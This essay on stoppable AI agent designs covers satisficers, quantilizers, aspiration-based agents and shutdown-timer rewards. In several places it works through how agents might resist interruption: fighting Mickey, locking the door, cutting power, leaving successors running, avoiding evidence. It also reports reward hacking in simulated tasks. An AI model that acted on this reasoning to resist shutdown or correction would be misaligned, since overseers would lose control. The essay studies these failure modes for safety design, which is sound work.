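A satisficer can accept becoming a maximiser because no amount of expected utility above its threshold is too much. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer must instead keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) treats it as one of a family of agents that maximise $f(E(U))$, where $f$ rises in some places and falls in others. For an ordinary satisficer, $f$ steps up at the threshold and stays up, so more expected utility never lowers it. For a doubly bounded satisficer, $f$ drops again at the upper limit, which a maximiser of $U$ will usually exceed.

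His example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. The agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one of the three actions, each with equal probability, and the agent must choose between the other two. A policy says what it would choose from each pair, so there are eight policies:

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | **5** |
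| 5 | 10 | 0 | **5** |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Only the first two policies fall within the range, and both have circular preferences. The first chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, much like Omohundro's traveller. No utility function can represent circular preferences, so an expected utility maximiser would not follow either policy. Choosing at random from each pair also averages 5 and is also acceptable.

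The agent in this example has no need to change itself. It can wait to see which action disappears, take 5 if that is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting may leave it with only 0 and 4, and no choice between those has an expectation above 4. The agent would therefore have reason to commit in advance to one of the circular policies. The design resists becoming a maximiser of $U$, but it isn't reflectively stable. Armstrong calls it highly unstable and expects it usually to turn into something else very quickly.

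The upper limit helps an agent stop when its utility counts output. A gold miner that must keep its expected total between 95 and 105 tonnes can't simply keep digging once it has 100. But it could dig up another 50 tonnes and throw them into the sea. Armstrong acknowledges a failure of this sort, in which the agent combines an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. For example, if the broomstick's probability of success must lie between 0.95 and 0.97, it can flood the workshop to make itself almost certain that the cauldron is full, then run a lottery with a 4% chance of emptying it.

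The limit can also give an agent a reason to stay uncertain. Armstrong imagines an agent whose goal is to keep its belief in some claim between 40% and 60%, when a videotape would settle the question. Its best move is not to watch the tape. If its belief is at 30%, it might have an unreliable witness watch the tape and describe it vaguely, to try to bring its belief into the range. A broomstick built this way would have no reason to keep checking the water, but it might avoid looking at the cauldron at all.

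### Where to set the threshold

The threshold determines how much work the broomstick must do before it may stop. With the earlier figures for how fast pouring removes doubt, it needs no extra buckets after the first ten at a threshold of 0.95, 22 extra at 0.9999 and 66 extra at 0.999999. At a threshold of exactly 1, it may never stop. More water cannot resolve some doubts, such as whether the camera works, so a very high threshold will also lead it to add cameras and guards.

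Sometimes no available plan reaches the threshold, and then the rule doesn't say what to do. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post assumes that the agent would make the same decisions as a maximiser until it got there. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated what one kind of satisficing learner does in this position. The learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines that pay 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. It gives each machine $i$ the value

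$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of its plays that went to that machine, $\bar r_i$ is the machine's average payout so far and $S$ is the threshold, and it plays the machine with the highest value.

Suppose the learner has played machine A 80 times with an average of 0.5, and machine B 20 times with an average of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.45, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the learner stays with A. With a threshold of 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so it switches to B, the machine it has tried less. The learner therefore tends to stay with a familiar machine if its average is above the threshold, and to explore when no machine's average is high enough.

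Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines each, with each machine's payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They measured regret, the total expected payout lost by not always playing the best machine. In one condition they set the threshold halfway between the best machine and the second best, about 0.83 on average, so that only the best machine qualified. The learner had lower regret there than SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing method. In the other condition they set the threshold at 1.0, which in practice no machine reaches. The learner never settled on a machine, and its regret grew linearly.

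A version that could lower its threshold did much better, and again beat SAT-UCB⁺. It uses either the original threshold or a level that approaches the best average payout seen so far as evidence accumulates, whichever is lower. The simulations covered only machines with fixed odds, and the learner plays in every round, so it can stop searching but not stop acting. Still, the result counts against the idea that a demanding threshold is the cautious choice, because an agent that can't reach its threshold has no point at which it may stop searching.

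Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when good options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. An agent meant to stop should not have a threshold that rises with success, because each easy success would give it more to do. The rule that Shinriki and colleagues used is a better model because it never raises the threshold above its original level. Simon's house seller starts with a high price and lowers it as he learns what buyers will pay. If he starts too high, he loses a few weeks, but a powerful agent that starts too high may at first have only drastic plans that meet its threshold.

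A designer should therefore estimate how often harmless methods succeed and set the threshold clearly below that. If carrying buckets fills the cauldron 99.9% of the time, a 95% threshold is low enough. If it works only 90% of the time, a 95% threshold rules it out and leaves only bursting the water main. A 50% threshold would allow both methods, but it would also accept a broomstick that leaves the cauldron empty half the time.

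Even a well-chosen threshold gives little protection if someone interrupts the job. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* notes that a satisficer does little while its threshold is safe, but would use everything it has against an opponent who threatened that threshold. If Mickey tries to stop the broomstick after five buckets, giving way leaves almost no chance of a full cauldron, so any acceptable plan involves getting past him. Armstrong wanted the threshold to depend on how hard the goal turns out to be, so that the agent would give up if it could succeed only by disrupting the world. The broomstick could then give way to Mickey, provided it counts his objection as a difficulty and not as an obstacle to remove.

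## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The satisficing broomstick has no reason to choose carrying ten buckets over bursting the water main. Researchers call the restraint it lacks mild optimisation. If someone asks a mild optimiser to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops, without pursuing tiny improvements to its score.

Mild optimisation would complement a ceiling on utility and a penalty for side effects, because an agent that optimises less hard is less likely to expose a mistake in either. The agent's methods have to be mild too, which rules out building a powerful optimiser to paint a car. Ideally, the designer could also choose how hard the agent tries.

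### Choosing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has a setting of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the workshop paper in which Taylor presented the design the following year. The designer supplies a utility function, a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions. For example, $\gamma$ might give the probability that a human worker would take each action. The agent then does three things:

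1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the trusted probabilities until they reach $q$.
3. It picks one action at random from this group, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

An action inside the group therefore has probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and an action outside it has probability 0. An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. With $q=1$, the agent imitates the workers. As $q$ approaches 0, it turns into a maximiser that can choose only among actions a worker might take.

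There is a rough way to build a quantilizer with $q=0.1$: draw ten plans at random from the trusted distribution and carry out the best one. The agent can carry out a terrible plan only if that plan turns up among the ten, so the plan's probability is at most ten times what it was before. The exact quantilizer obeys the same limit. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

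where $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is thus at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of imitating the workers. The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought to mention in the utility function.

No agent that guarantees this bound for every possible cost can get more expected utility than a quantilizer. If an agent gave some action more than $1/q$ times its trusted probability, and all of the cost came from that action, the agent would break the bound. An agent therefore gets the most expected utility within the bound by giving the best actions $1/q$ times their trusted probability, as a quantilizer does.

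### How often it works late

Suppose the trusted workers at a gold mine stop late on 0.1% of days. If stopping late has a cost of 1 and stopping on time has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of stopping late. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that chooses among plans for a whole day then stops late on at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of days.

Workers probably produce the most gold on the days when they stay late. Those plans would then be at the top of the ranking, and the quantilizer would stop late exactly as often as this upper limit allows. If late days were instead spread evenly through the ranking, it would stop late no more often than the workers do.

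Suppose the workers' output is spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes a day, and the late days are the 0.1% with the highest output. The choice of $q$ then has these effects:

| $q$ | Average output (tonnes) | Days on which the agent stops late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 100% |

Lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the output. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds only 4.5 tonnes and makes late stopping ten times as common. At 0.001 the agent works late every day. A designer could lower the ranking of late plans by subtracting points for lateness, but the bound matters most when the designer has forgotten such a penalty or set it incorrectly.

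The agent can't do better than the best a trusted worker might achieve. This may be a small loss for routine work, but it is a large one if the job needs a plan that people would come up with once in a million attempts, because $q$ would have to be about one in a million for the agent to have a good chance of choosing it. The agent could then be a million times as likely as a person to do something disastrous.

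### Many small choices

The bound applies to each choice the agent makes. Over 250 working days, a quantilizer that stops late on 1% of days has a 92% chance of stopping late at least once, compared with 22% for the workers. Its expected number of late days is still only ten times the workers' (2.5 instead of 0.25).

The bound weakens much more when causing a harm takes several choices in a row. Suppose the agent decides every hour, starting at five o'clock, whether to carry on. A worker stays past five on 0.1% of days, and each hour after that, a worker who is still there has a 10% chance of staying another hour. Working until one in the morning takes eight such decisions, so a worker stays that late on one day in ten billion.

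An agent that applies $q=0.1$ to each decision separately stays past five on 1% of days. At six o'clock, carrying on makes up exactly the best tenth of what a worker would do, so the agent always carries on. It does the same at seven and every hour after that, so it works until one in the morning on 1% of days, 100 million times as often as the workers do. In general, $n$ separate choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by up to $(1/q)^n$.

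The designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize over whole evenings, which limits the increase to a factor of ten. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so searching whole plans quickly becomes impractical. If the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for being in particular states of the world, a faster method is to limit how much more often the agent enters any state than a trusted worker would. This covers "still digging at one in the morning" if the agent's model includes such a state.

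### What the workers teach

A quantilizer stops only because the plans it copies include stopping, so it is only as reliable about this as its trusted distribution. People go home because they are tired or their shift has ended, but the agent copies what they do without sharing those reasons. The designer therefore has to make sure that the examples cover the end of the job as well as the work. If the records end while people are still working, the distribution contains no stopping. Its failure rate is then 100%, so a guarantee that the agent will fail at most ten times as often gives no protection.

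The designer would probably have to train a model to predict what workers do, and the bound would then apply to the failure rate the model predicts. If the workers stop late on 0.1% of days but the model predicts 1%, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could stop late on 10% of days.

A further difficulty concerns ordinary actions that have large hidden effects. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides what the designer wants into a stated reward $U$ and a hidden part $I$. Suppose the hidden part averages at least $-k$ when people do the job. If it can never be positive, a quantilizer guarantees

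$$E[U+I] \;\ge\; E[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

If the hidden part can also be very good, this guarantee no longer holds. Imagine 100 equally likely plans, one with a hidden loss of 1,000 and another with a hidden gain of 1,000, so that imitating people does no harm on average. If the plan with the loss is among the ten best by stated reward and the plan with the gain isn't, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ loses 100 on average. The limit on how often the agent stops late still holds, because lateness has been defined as a pure cost, but the designer can't infer from this limit that the agent's work does more good than harm overall.

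Carey also compared quantilizers with reward-maximising agents in three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that differed from the real aim. In two of the tasks, the maximiser in a sense failed to finish. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive out of a valley to a finishing line as quickly as possible, but its reward depended on how far to the right the car was at each moment. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the line. In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and keep scoring. In the third task, Hopper, a simulated robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over instead of moving along.

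For the quantilizers, Carey trained neural networks to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations from sets of 380 to 3,835 per task. They beat the maximisers in all three tasks on the real measure of performance. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from copying people, and selecting the best demonstrations seems to have added little. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum where researchers developed much of this theory, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

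### Aiming for a number

Even a quantilizer treats more utility as better, and its best tenth includes the most extreme plans a worker might try. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that avoids ranking plans by utility. Its agents receive a target, called an aspiration, for some measurable quantity. For example, the designer might ask a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

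Like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, an agent with a target for an expected value could still choose extreme plans. For example, an agent meant to restore the pre-industrial temperature on average could toss a weighted coin to decide between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA team's 2024 post *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes a method that can use moderate actions instead.

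Before it starts, the agent uses its model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected total it could achieve from each state and after each action. At every step, it then does the following:

1. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current target, and one whose target is no lower.
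3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
4. It acts, observes the new state, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the old target had in the action's range.

The post's example is a household robot that buys apples. The robot can walk to the market, which always works, or take a bus, which arrives before closing time on two days out of three. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. The expected number of apples is therefore 3 to 6 if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and 0 if it stays at home.

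Suppose the household wants 3.5 apples on average. Both walking and the bus have ranges that contain 3.5, so the robot may choose either. If it takes the bus, its target lies three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4. On reaching the market, it moves to the same position between 3 and 6, which gives a new target of 5.25. It meets this by buying six apples with probability 0.75 and three with probability 0.25. If it arrives too late, it goes home with nothing. The average comes out right:

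$$\tfrac23 \times 5.25 + \tfrac13 \times 0 = 3.5$$

If the robot walks instead, its target at the market stays at 3.5, and it buys six apples with probability 1/6 and three otherwise. The average is still 3.5, but the robot always brings home at least three apples. The variance of the number of apples is 1.25, compared with 7.25 for the bus. A designer who wants steady results can therefore get the robot to walk by telling it to prefer plans with low variance.

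The SatisfIA team proved that the method meets the target on average if the model predicts the world correctly and the initial target lies within the initial range. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The probabilities in step 3 keep the average on target across the agent's choices, and the rescaling in step 4 keeps it on target across random outcomes. If the initial target lies outside the range, no plan can meet it, and the agent can tell the designer so before acting. This improves on a satisficer that starts work and keeps looking for a way to reach an impossible threshold.

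### When the miner already has enough

An agent can meet a target on average without stopping when it has enough. Suppose a miner has two days to produce 100 tonnes of gold. On the first day it sets off a blast that yields either 80 tonnes or 20, with equal probability. On the second it can dig any amount up to 100 tonnes. Once it chooses to blast, its expected total can be anywhere from 50 to 150 tonnes, and 100 is halfway between them. The basic method therefore sets the second-day target at 50 tonnes, halfway between 0 and 100, whatever the blast yields.

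The miner digs 50 tonnes on the second day and ends up with either 130 or 70. The average is 100, as the theorem guarantees, but after a lucky blast the miner digs 50 tonnes when it needed only 20 more. Its second-day target depends on how much it could still dig, not on how much it already has.

A designer can correct this by setting the next target to the tonnage still needed, which is 20 tonnes after the lucky blast and 80 after the unlucky one. The miner then gets exactly 100 tonnes in either case. The general scheme in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* allows this, because it requires only that each new target be achievable and that the resulting totals average to the original target.

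A miner that has met its gold target doesn't necessarily switch off. Its remaining target is zero, which it can meet by idling or, if the target is for the amount it holds, by digging up more gold and throwing it away. The agent becomes inactive only when it reaches a terminal state, which the designer must write into the model. In the apple example, the episode ends when the robot gets home, a member of the household calls it, or its battery runs out. The proof assumes that every episode ends, because it requires a finite model in which no state recurs.

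The method removes one reason for an agent to resist being switched off early. The robot on its way to the market doesn't have to prevent the bus from being late, because it can make up the shortfall by buying more on days when the bus is on time. In the same way, an agent that might be switched off early can aim higher in the cases where it keeps running. But the rule doesn't forbid the agent from protecting itself, and if only an uninterrupted run would meet the target, the agent has to prevent the interruption.

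### Stopping as part of the target

*Non-maximizing policies* extends the method to several quantities at once. The designer specifies a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit in total at no more than one euro each. The set must be convex, which means that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The quantities can also be the probabilities of particular events. A designer could therefore require at least a 95% chance that the job gets done and at most a 1% chance that the agent is still running at midnight:

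$$(P_{\text{done}},\, P_{\text{late}}) \in [0.95,\,1] \times [0,\,0.01]$$

If some plan satisfies both conditions and the model is right, the agent will meet them. The quantilizer's 1% came from the habits of its workers, but here the designer chooses the figure. However, this approach depends more on the model. An agent with a faulty model of its own clock could satisfy the condition in its calculations and still be running at midnight, while the quantilizer's bound holds however badly it predicts the results of its actions.

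The agent handles several quantities much as it handles one. It picks one action freely, then mixes in others that pull the averages back towards the target, giving the free choice as much probability as possible. The paper's numerical experiments used randomly generated environments with two actions and two possible outcomes at each step. They suggest that the work of finding suitable reference plans grows only in proportion to the number of quantities. The paper also reports preliminary experiments in which agents learned the single-quantity version by trial and error, without being given a model. The experiments test whether the method is practical to compute, not whether such agents behave more safely or stop sooner than maximisers.

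The safety argument depends on how the designer uses the free choice. A target in the middle of the range usually leaves many acceptable plans. If a household demands an average of six apples, however, the robot has only one acceptable plan, the same one a maximiser would choose. The paper suggests preferring plans that stay close to a default way of doing the job or have predictable results. It warns against simply minimising distance from the default or unpredictability, since that would bring back the dangers of extreme optimisation. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

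One of the suggested measures, disordering potential, bears directly on stopping. It is the greatest unpredictability, measured as entropy, that the agent could cause from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. If each of three actions leads with certainty to a different terminal state, the disordering potential is $\log 3$. In a terminal state it is zero, because the agent can do nothing more. Other things being equal, an agent that favours low values will therefore tend to finish early. But the calculation ends with the episode, so it leaves out any disorder that the agent sets in motion but that breaks out later.

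## Goals that end at a fixed time

An aspiration-based agent stops acting only when it reaches a terminal state, so its designer still has to decide what ends the job. The simplest choice is a fixed time. A time-bounded agent has a utility function that counts only what happens before that time. For example, a time-bounded gold miner might get one point for every tonne it produces before midnight on Friday and nothing for any tonne after that.

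*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats this kind of deadline as a property of the agent's utility function more than of its surroundings. It defines a deadline as a time before which an action earns the same utility whenever it is taken, and after which actions have no effect on utility. The same surroundings could have a deadline or its opposite, a starter's pistol, depending on the utility function.

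The miner, like the broomstick after 1pm, has no reason to stop after the deadline, so the designer has to give it one.

### A fixed date and a moving one

A designer could have the miner count only gold produced before midnight on Friday, or only gold produced in the next 24 hours. Both rules set a time limit, but under the second the limit is always 24 hours away, so new gold never stops counting.

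A moving horizon can also make an agent defeat its own plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a single prize at any step. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one prefers to wait for the 2/3. At the second step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never collects the prize. An agent that counts only the first ten steps waits until the tenth and takes 10/11.

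An agent is time-consistent if it never has reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly when this holds. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives at time $k$ to a reward at time $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

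The weights on the remaining rewards must keep the same proportions as time passes. They do under a fixed deadline, where Thursday's gold has a weight of 1 and Saturday's a weight of 0 whatever day the agent calculates them. Under a moving horizon the proportions change, because Thursday's gold has a weight of 0 on Monday and 1 on Wednesday.

If the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, the one consistent rule is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same fraction for each step of delay. Much of the theory of artificial agents assumes this rule. Under it, the weights shrink but never reach zero, so the agent always has something to gain by continuing.

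An agent with a clock has more freedom, because its reward can depend on the date. If $R_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, the utility of a history $h$ that starts at time $t_0$ is

$$U(t_0, h) = \sum_{t \ge t_0} R_t(h(t))$$

Provided the total stays finite, the schedule of rewards can take almost any form. When a history consists of a first part $h_1$ followed by a second part $h_2$, its utility is the sum of the two:

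$$U(t_0, h_1h_2) = U(t_0, h_1) + U(t_0 + |h_1|,\, h_2)$$

where $|h_1|$ is the length of the first part. At step 7, the agent therefore ranks its options for the remaining steps just as it ranked them at step 1. The reward changes with the date, but the agent knew about the change from the start and has no reason to regret it.

Such an agent can plan backwards from the end. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) defines a runtime-limited agent, which takes exactly $n$ actions and collects $n$ rewards. With no actions left, the value of every state is zero. With one action left, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. With two left, it adds the value it has just calculated for the last action to the expected reward of each option, and it repeats this step back to the start.

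By definition, this agent takes no further actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) similarly gives its agent a fixed lifetime, after which it does not care what happens, and remarks that "presumably the agent is then retired", which means someone else retires it.

### The shutdown timer

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a reward schedule that gives the agent a reason to retire itself. For the first $\tau$ steps, the agent earns ordinary rewards for its task, each between a lowest value $r_{\min}$ and a highest value $r_{\max}$. At the next step it gets 0 if it is in a shutdown state, which is a state it cannot leave. Otherwise it incurs a penalty of

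$$P = C\,\tau\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

Here $\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ is the largest difference that the agent's performance on the task could make to its total. The designer chooses $C$, a number greater than 1.

Suppose an optimal agent has a probability $x$ of still running when the penalty falls due. It can earn at most $\tau r_{\max}$ from the task, so its expected utility is at most $\tau r_{\max} - xP$. Suppose also that some plan is certain to shut the agent down in time. Even if that plan does the task as badly as possible, it has an expected utility of at least $\tau r_{\min}$. An optimal agent does at least as well as any other plan, so

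$$\tau r_{\max} - xP \;\ge\; \tau r_{\min} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \;\le\; \frac{\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{P} = \frac{1}{C}$$

The agent therefore shuts down on time with a probability of at least $1 - 1/C$.

For example, suppose the task lasts 10 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and $C = 100$. The total reward is at most 10 points, and the penalty for running late is 1,000 points. An agent with a 2% chance of running late would lose 20 points on average, more than it could gain from the task, so it would do better to shut down at once and receive nothing. An optimal agent therefore shuts down on time with a probability of at least 99%.

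The agent will usually accept less than a 1% risk of being late, because a risk that large is worth taking only if it gains all 10 points. If a plan that is certain to end in shutdown earns 9 points, a riskier plan can earn at most 1 more, so the agent will accept at most a 0.1% chance of being late.

The designer chooses the size of the timer's penalty for lateness, which is large but finite. This is weaker than an absolute ban, which an ordinary utility scale can't represent.

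The proof needs only one penalty step, but adding more is wise. If there is only one and the agent fails to stop in time for it, the agent has nothing left to gain or lose, and so no reason to stop later. If the penalty recurs at each of the next thousand steps, a late agent still gains by stopping as soon as it can.

### If no plan is certain to work

By Cromwell's rule, the agent should never be completely sure that it will shut down. Its off switch might stick, or some part of it might keep running on a machine it has forgotten. The proof assumes that this problem does not arise.

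If the agent in the example instead sees a 1% chance that it will still be running after it tries to stop, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points. The agent would therefore give up as much as 10 points, the most it could get from the task, to remove that chance. It might spend all ten steps making its shutdown more certain and do none of the work.

Some of these precautions are harmless. If each attempt to shut down takes one step and fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the agent could start a step early to leave time for a second attempt. This loses at most 1 point of task reward and lowers the expected penalty from 10 points to 0.1. A third attempt isn't worth another step. But if the switch is broken, every attempt fails, and the agent would have to find another way to stop. It might cut the power to the building, because a blackout lowers its score only if the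 designer included a penalty for blackouts.

The designer can limit this by choosing a smaller penalty. If even the most reliable plan has a probability $\varepsilon$ of failing to stop the agent, the same proof gives

$$x \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{C}$$

while the agent would give up at most $\varepsilon P$ points to remove the doubt, a fraction $\varepsilon C$ of what the task could pay. With the ten-step task and a 0.1% chance of failure, the trade-off looks like this:

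| $C$ | Penalty | Highest chance of running late | What the agent would give up to remove the 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.1% | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 10 points, the whole task |

Raising $C$ far beyond $1/\varepsilon$ hardly makes the agent more likely to stop on time, and it makes the agent care about little except stopping. Here davidad advises against demanding more certainty than the off switch can deliver. If designers followed this advice, the agent would have too little to gain from drastic precautions, such as building a second agent to make sure it stops.

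That seems right while precautions take time away from the task. But an agent that finishes in five steps has five left over and no better use for them, so it would work on a one-in-a-million doubt worth only 0.001 points. If a satisficing rule let the agent accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 9 points, it could ignore that doubt.

### Doubt about the time

A miner with a plain deadline and no penalty may never stop digging, because it can never be quite sure of the time. Suppose its clock shows that midnight has passed, but the miner thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the clock is fast and an hour remains. An hour's digging yields a tonne, so carrying on is worth an expected 0.001 points, while idling is worth nothing. The miner therefore keeps digging.

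With the timer, the same doubt makes the agent stop early. Say that it can earn 1 point by working for one more step, but will incur the 1,000-point penalty if the deadline has come. If $p$ is the probability that there is still time, another step is worthwhile only if

$$p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 1{,}000$$

which requires $p$ to be above 99.9%. If the clock's error has a standard deviation of one minute and follows a bell curve, the agent leaves a margin of about three minutes. This matters little to an agent that works for a week, but it uses up almost a third of a ten-minute job.

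The reward has to depend on the actual time, not on what a clock shows. An agent rewarded according to a clock reading could stop the clock and go on collecting task rewards. If the reward depends on the actual time, tampering with the clock would only cause the agent to miss its own deadline, so it has a reason to protect the clock. An engineer still has to supply the time, and could put the source out of the agent's reach, for example on a space probe that broadcasts the time with a signature the agent can check but not forge. The agent might block the broadcast, so silence should count as the end of the period.

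An agent might even suspect that it could change the past. With a plain deadline, it would prefer a tiny chance of inventing a time machine and going back to earn more points over idling, since it has nothing else to gain. With the timer, the attempt isn't worthwhile, because improving the past could add at most 10 points and the agent would lose 1,000 by staying on to try.

### Shulman's objection

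The chess machine in Omohundro's 2008 talk also had a penalty for staying on too long. Carl Shulman objected that it would investigate any remaining doubt before shutting down, and in the talk it has more to doubt than the date and its opponent. The whole match could have been a simulation. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also know that physicists can't explain dark matter or reconcile quantum theory with gravity, so it could hardly be sure that its understanding of the world was right.

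The objection assumes that the machine loses more by switching off wrongly than by staying on wrongly. The talk gives no figures for either loss, but the timer does. If the machine has a 0.1% doubt about its opponent, switching off carries an expected loss of at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points, while missing the deadline loses it 1,000. The machine may use any spare time to check the opponent's identity, but it will stop checking before the deadline. The same reasoning applies to a small doubt about whether the year is over.

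A doubt about whether switching off will work is more serious, because the machine multiplies its probability by the full penalty. If the machine gives a 0.1% probability to being in a simulation where the off switch does nothing, that possibility carries an expected loss of one point. Tyler replies to Shulman that a well-built agent won't act on such doubts without good evidence. But evidence matters here only because it changes the probability. With no evidence for a simulation, the machine might put the chance at one in a million, and a maximiser with nothing else to do would still act to avoid the expected loss of 0.001 points.

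Omohundro tried to remove the doubts by giving the machine no utility at all if the world is not as its designers think. Suppose the machine is 90% sure of the designers' picture. Then

$$EU(a) = 0.9 \times U(a \mid \text{picture right}) + 0.1 \times 0$$

and the action with the highest score is the same as if the picture were certainly right. The machine has no reason to investigate. Omohundro found this disturbing, because the machine's values would affect what it was willing to learn. If finding out the truth cost anything, it would prefer to act as though it lived in the world where it can get utility. He compared this to the choice in *The Matrix* between a pleasant illusion and an unpleasant reality.

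Tyler answers that even if this is so, the designers can set the utility of being off above the utility of concluding that the world is an illusion. For stopping, a machine that won't investigate is better than one that investigates forever. But it would also keep acting on the designers' assumptions about the world as evidence against them accumulated. If those assumptions were wrong about the clock or the off switch, the machine would fail to stop and would not investigate why.

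### Ten minutes of laundry

A deadline also limits what an agent can gain from power. Davidad's example is a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world needs at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin, because the takeover would not help it fold any laundry within those ten minutes.

Smaller grabs for power can still be worthwhile. Suppose the robot could make itself safe from interference by spending two of its ten minutes on it, perhaps by locking the door. It would then have eight minutes for folding. If it leaves the door alone and there is a probability $s$ that someone switches it off at the start, it expects $10(1-s)$ minutes. Locking the door is better if

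$$8 > 10(1-s), \quad \text{that is, if } s > 20\%$$

If the interruption would come at a random moment instead, the robot would lose only five minutes on average, so it would lock the door only if the risk exceeded 40%. A robot with a year of folding ahead would lock the door against a risk of about one in 260,000, because the two minutes this takes are such a small part of a year. It would also spend a day taking over the world if that were possible and the risk of shutdown were above about 0.3%.

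The robot may therefore still resist anyone who interrupts it early, and davidad accepts that the design is better described as bounded optimisation than as a way for people to correct an AI. The robot could also leave a successor running, or help longer-lived agents gain power in exchange for their help with the washing.

A ten-minute deadline gives less protection the more an agent can do in ten minutes, so a deadline that was safe for one generation of agents may be too long for the next. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from ARIA, the British research agency where davidad took this work further, observes that AI agents now produce more code in an hour than teams of people once did over much longer periods.

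Some dangerous behaviour benefits an agent immediately, so a short horizon does not remove the incentive for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies systems that can make people easier to please by changing what they want. Such influence often lowers reward at first and raises it later, so a short horizon can remove the incentive for it. But the paper also cites examples by Farquhar and colleagues in which influence raises reward within a single step, and a suggestion by Chen that a longer horizon can remove some incentives to influence people.

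A short horizon can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models agents that can't continue once their resources run out, and finds that they can shift from seeking risk to avoiding it as the horizon grows. Suppose the gold miner can dig one tonne an hour safely. It could instead dig two tonnes an hour in unpropped tunnels, with a 10% chance each hour of a collapse that yields nothing and closes the mine for good. If the mine's remaining hours are worth $V$ tonnes, the risky method is better when

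$$0.9\,(2 + V) > 1 + V, \quad \text{that is, when } V < 8$$

The miner plans backwards from the deadline, so it digs safely until six hours remain and then risks digging without props every hour after that. Its owners would have preferred that it keep using props, because they also want to use the mine next week.

### Work that takes longer than the deadline

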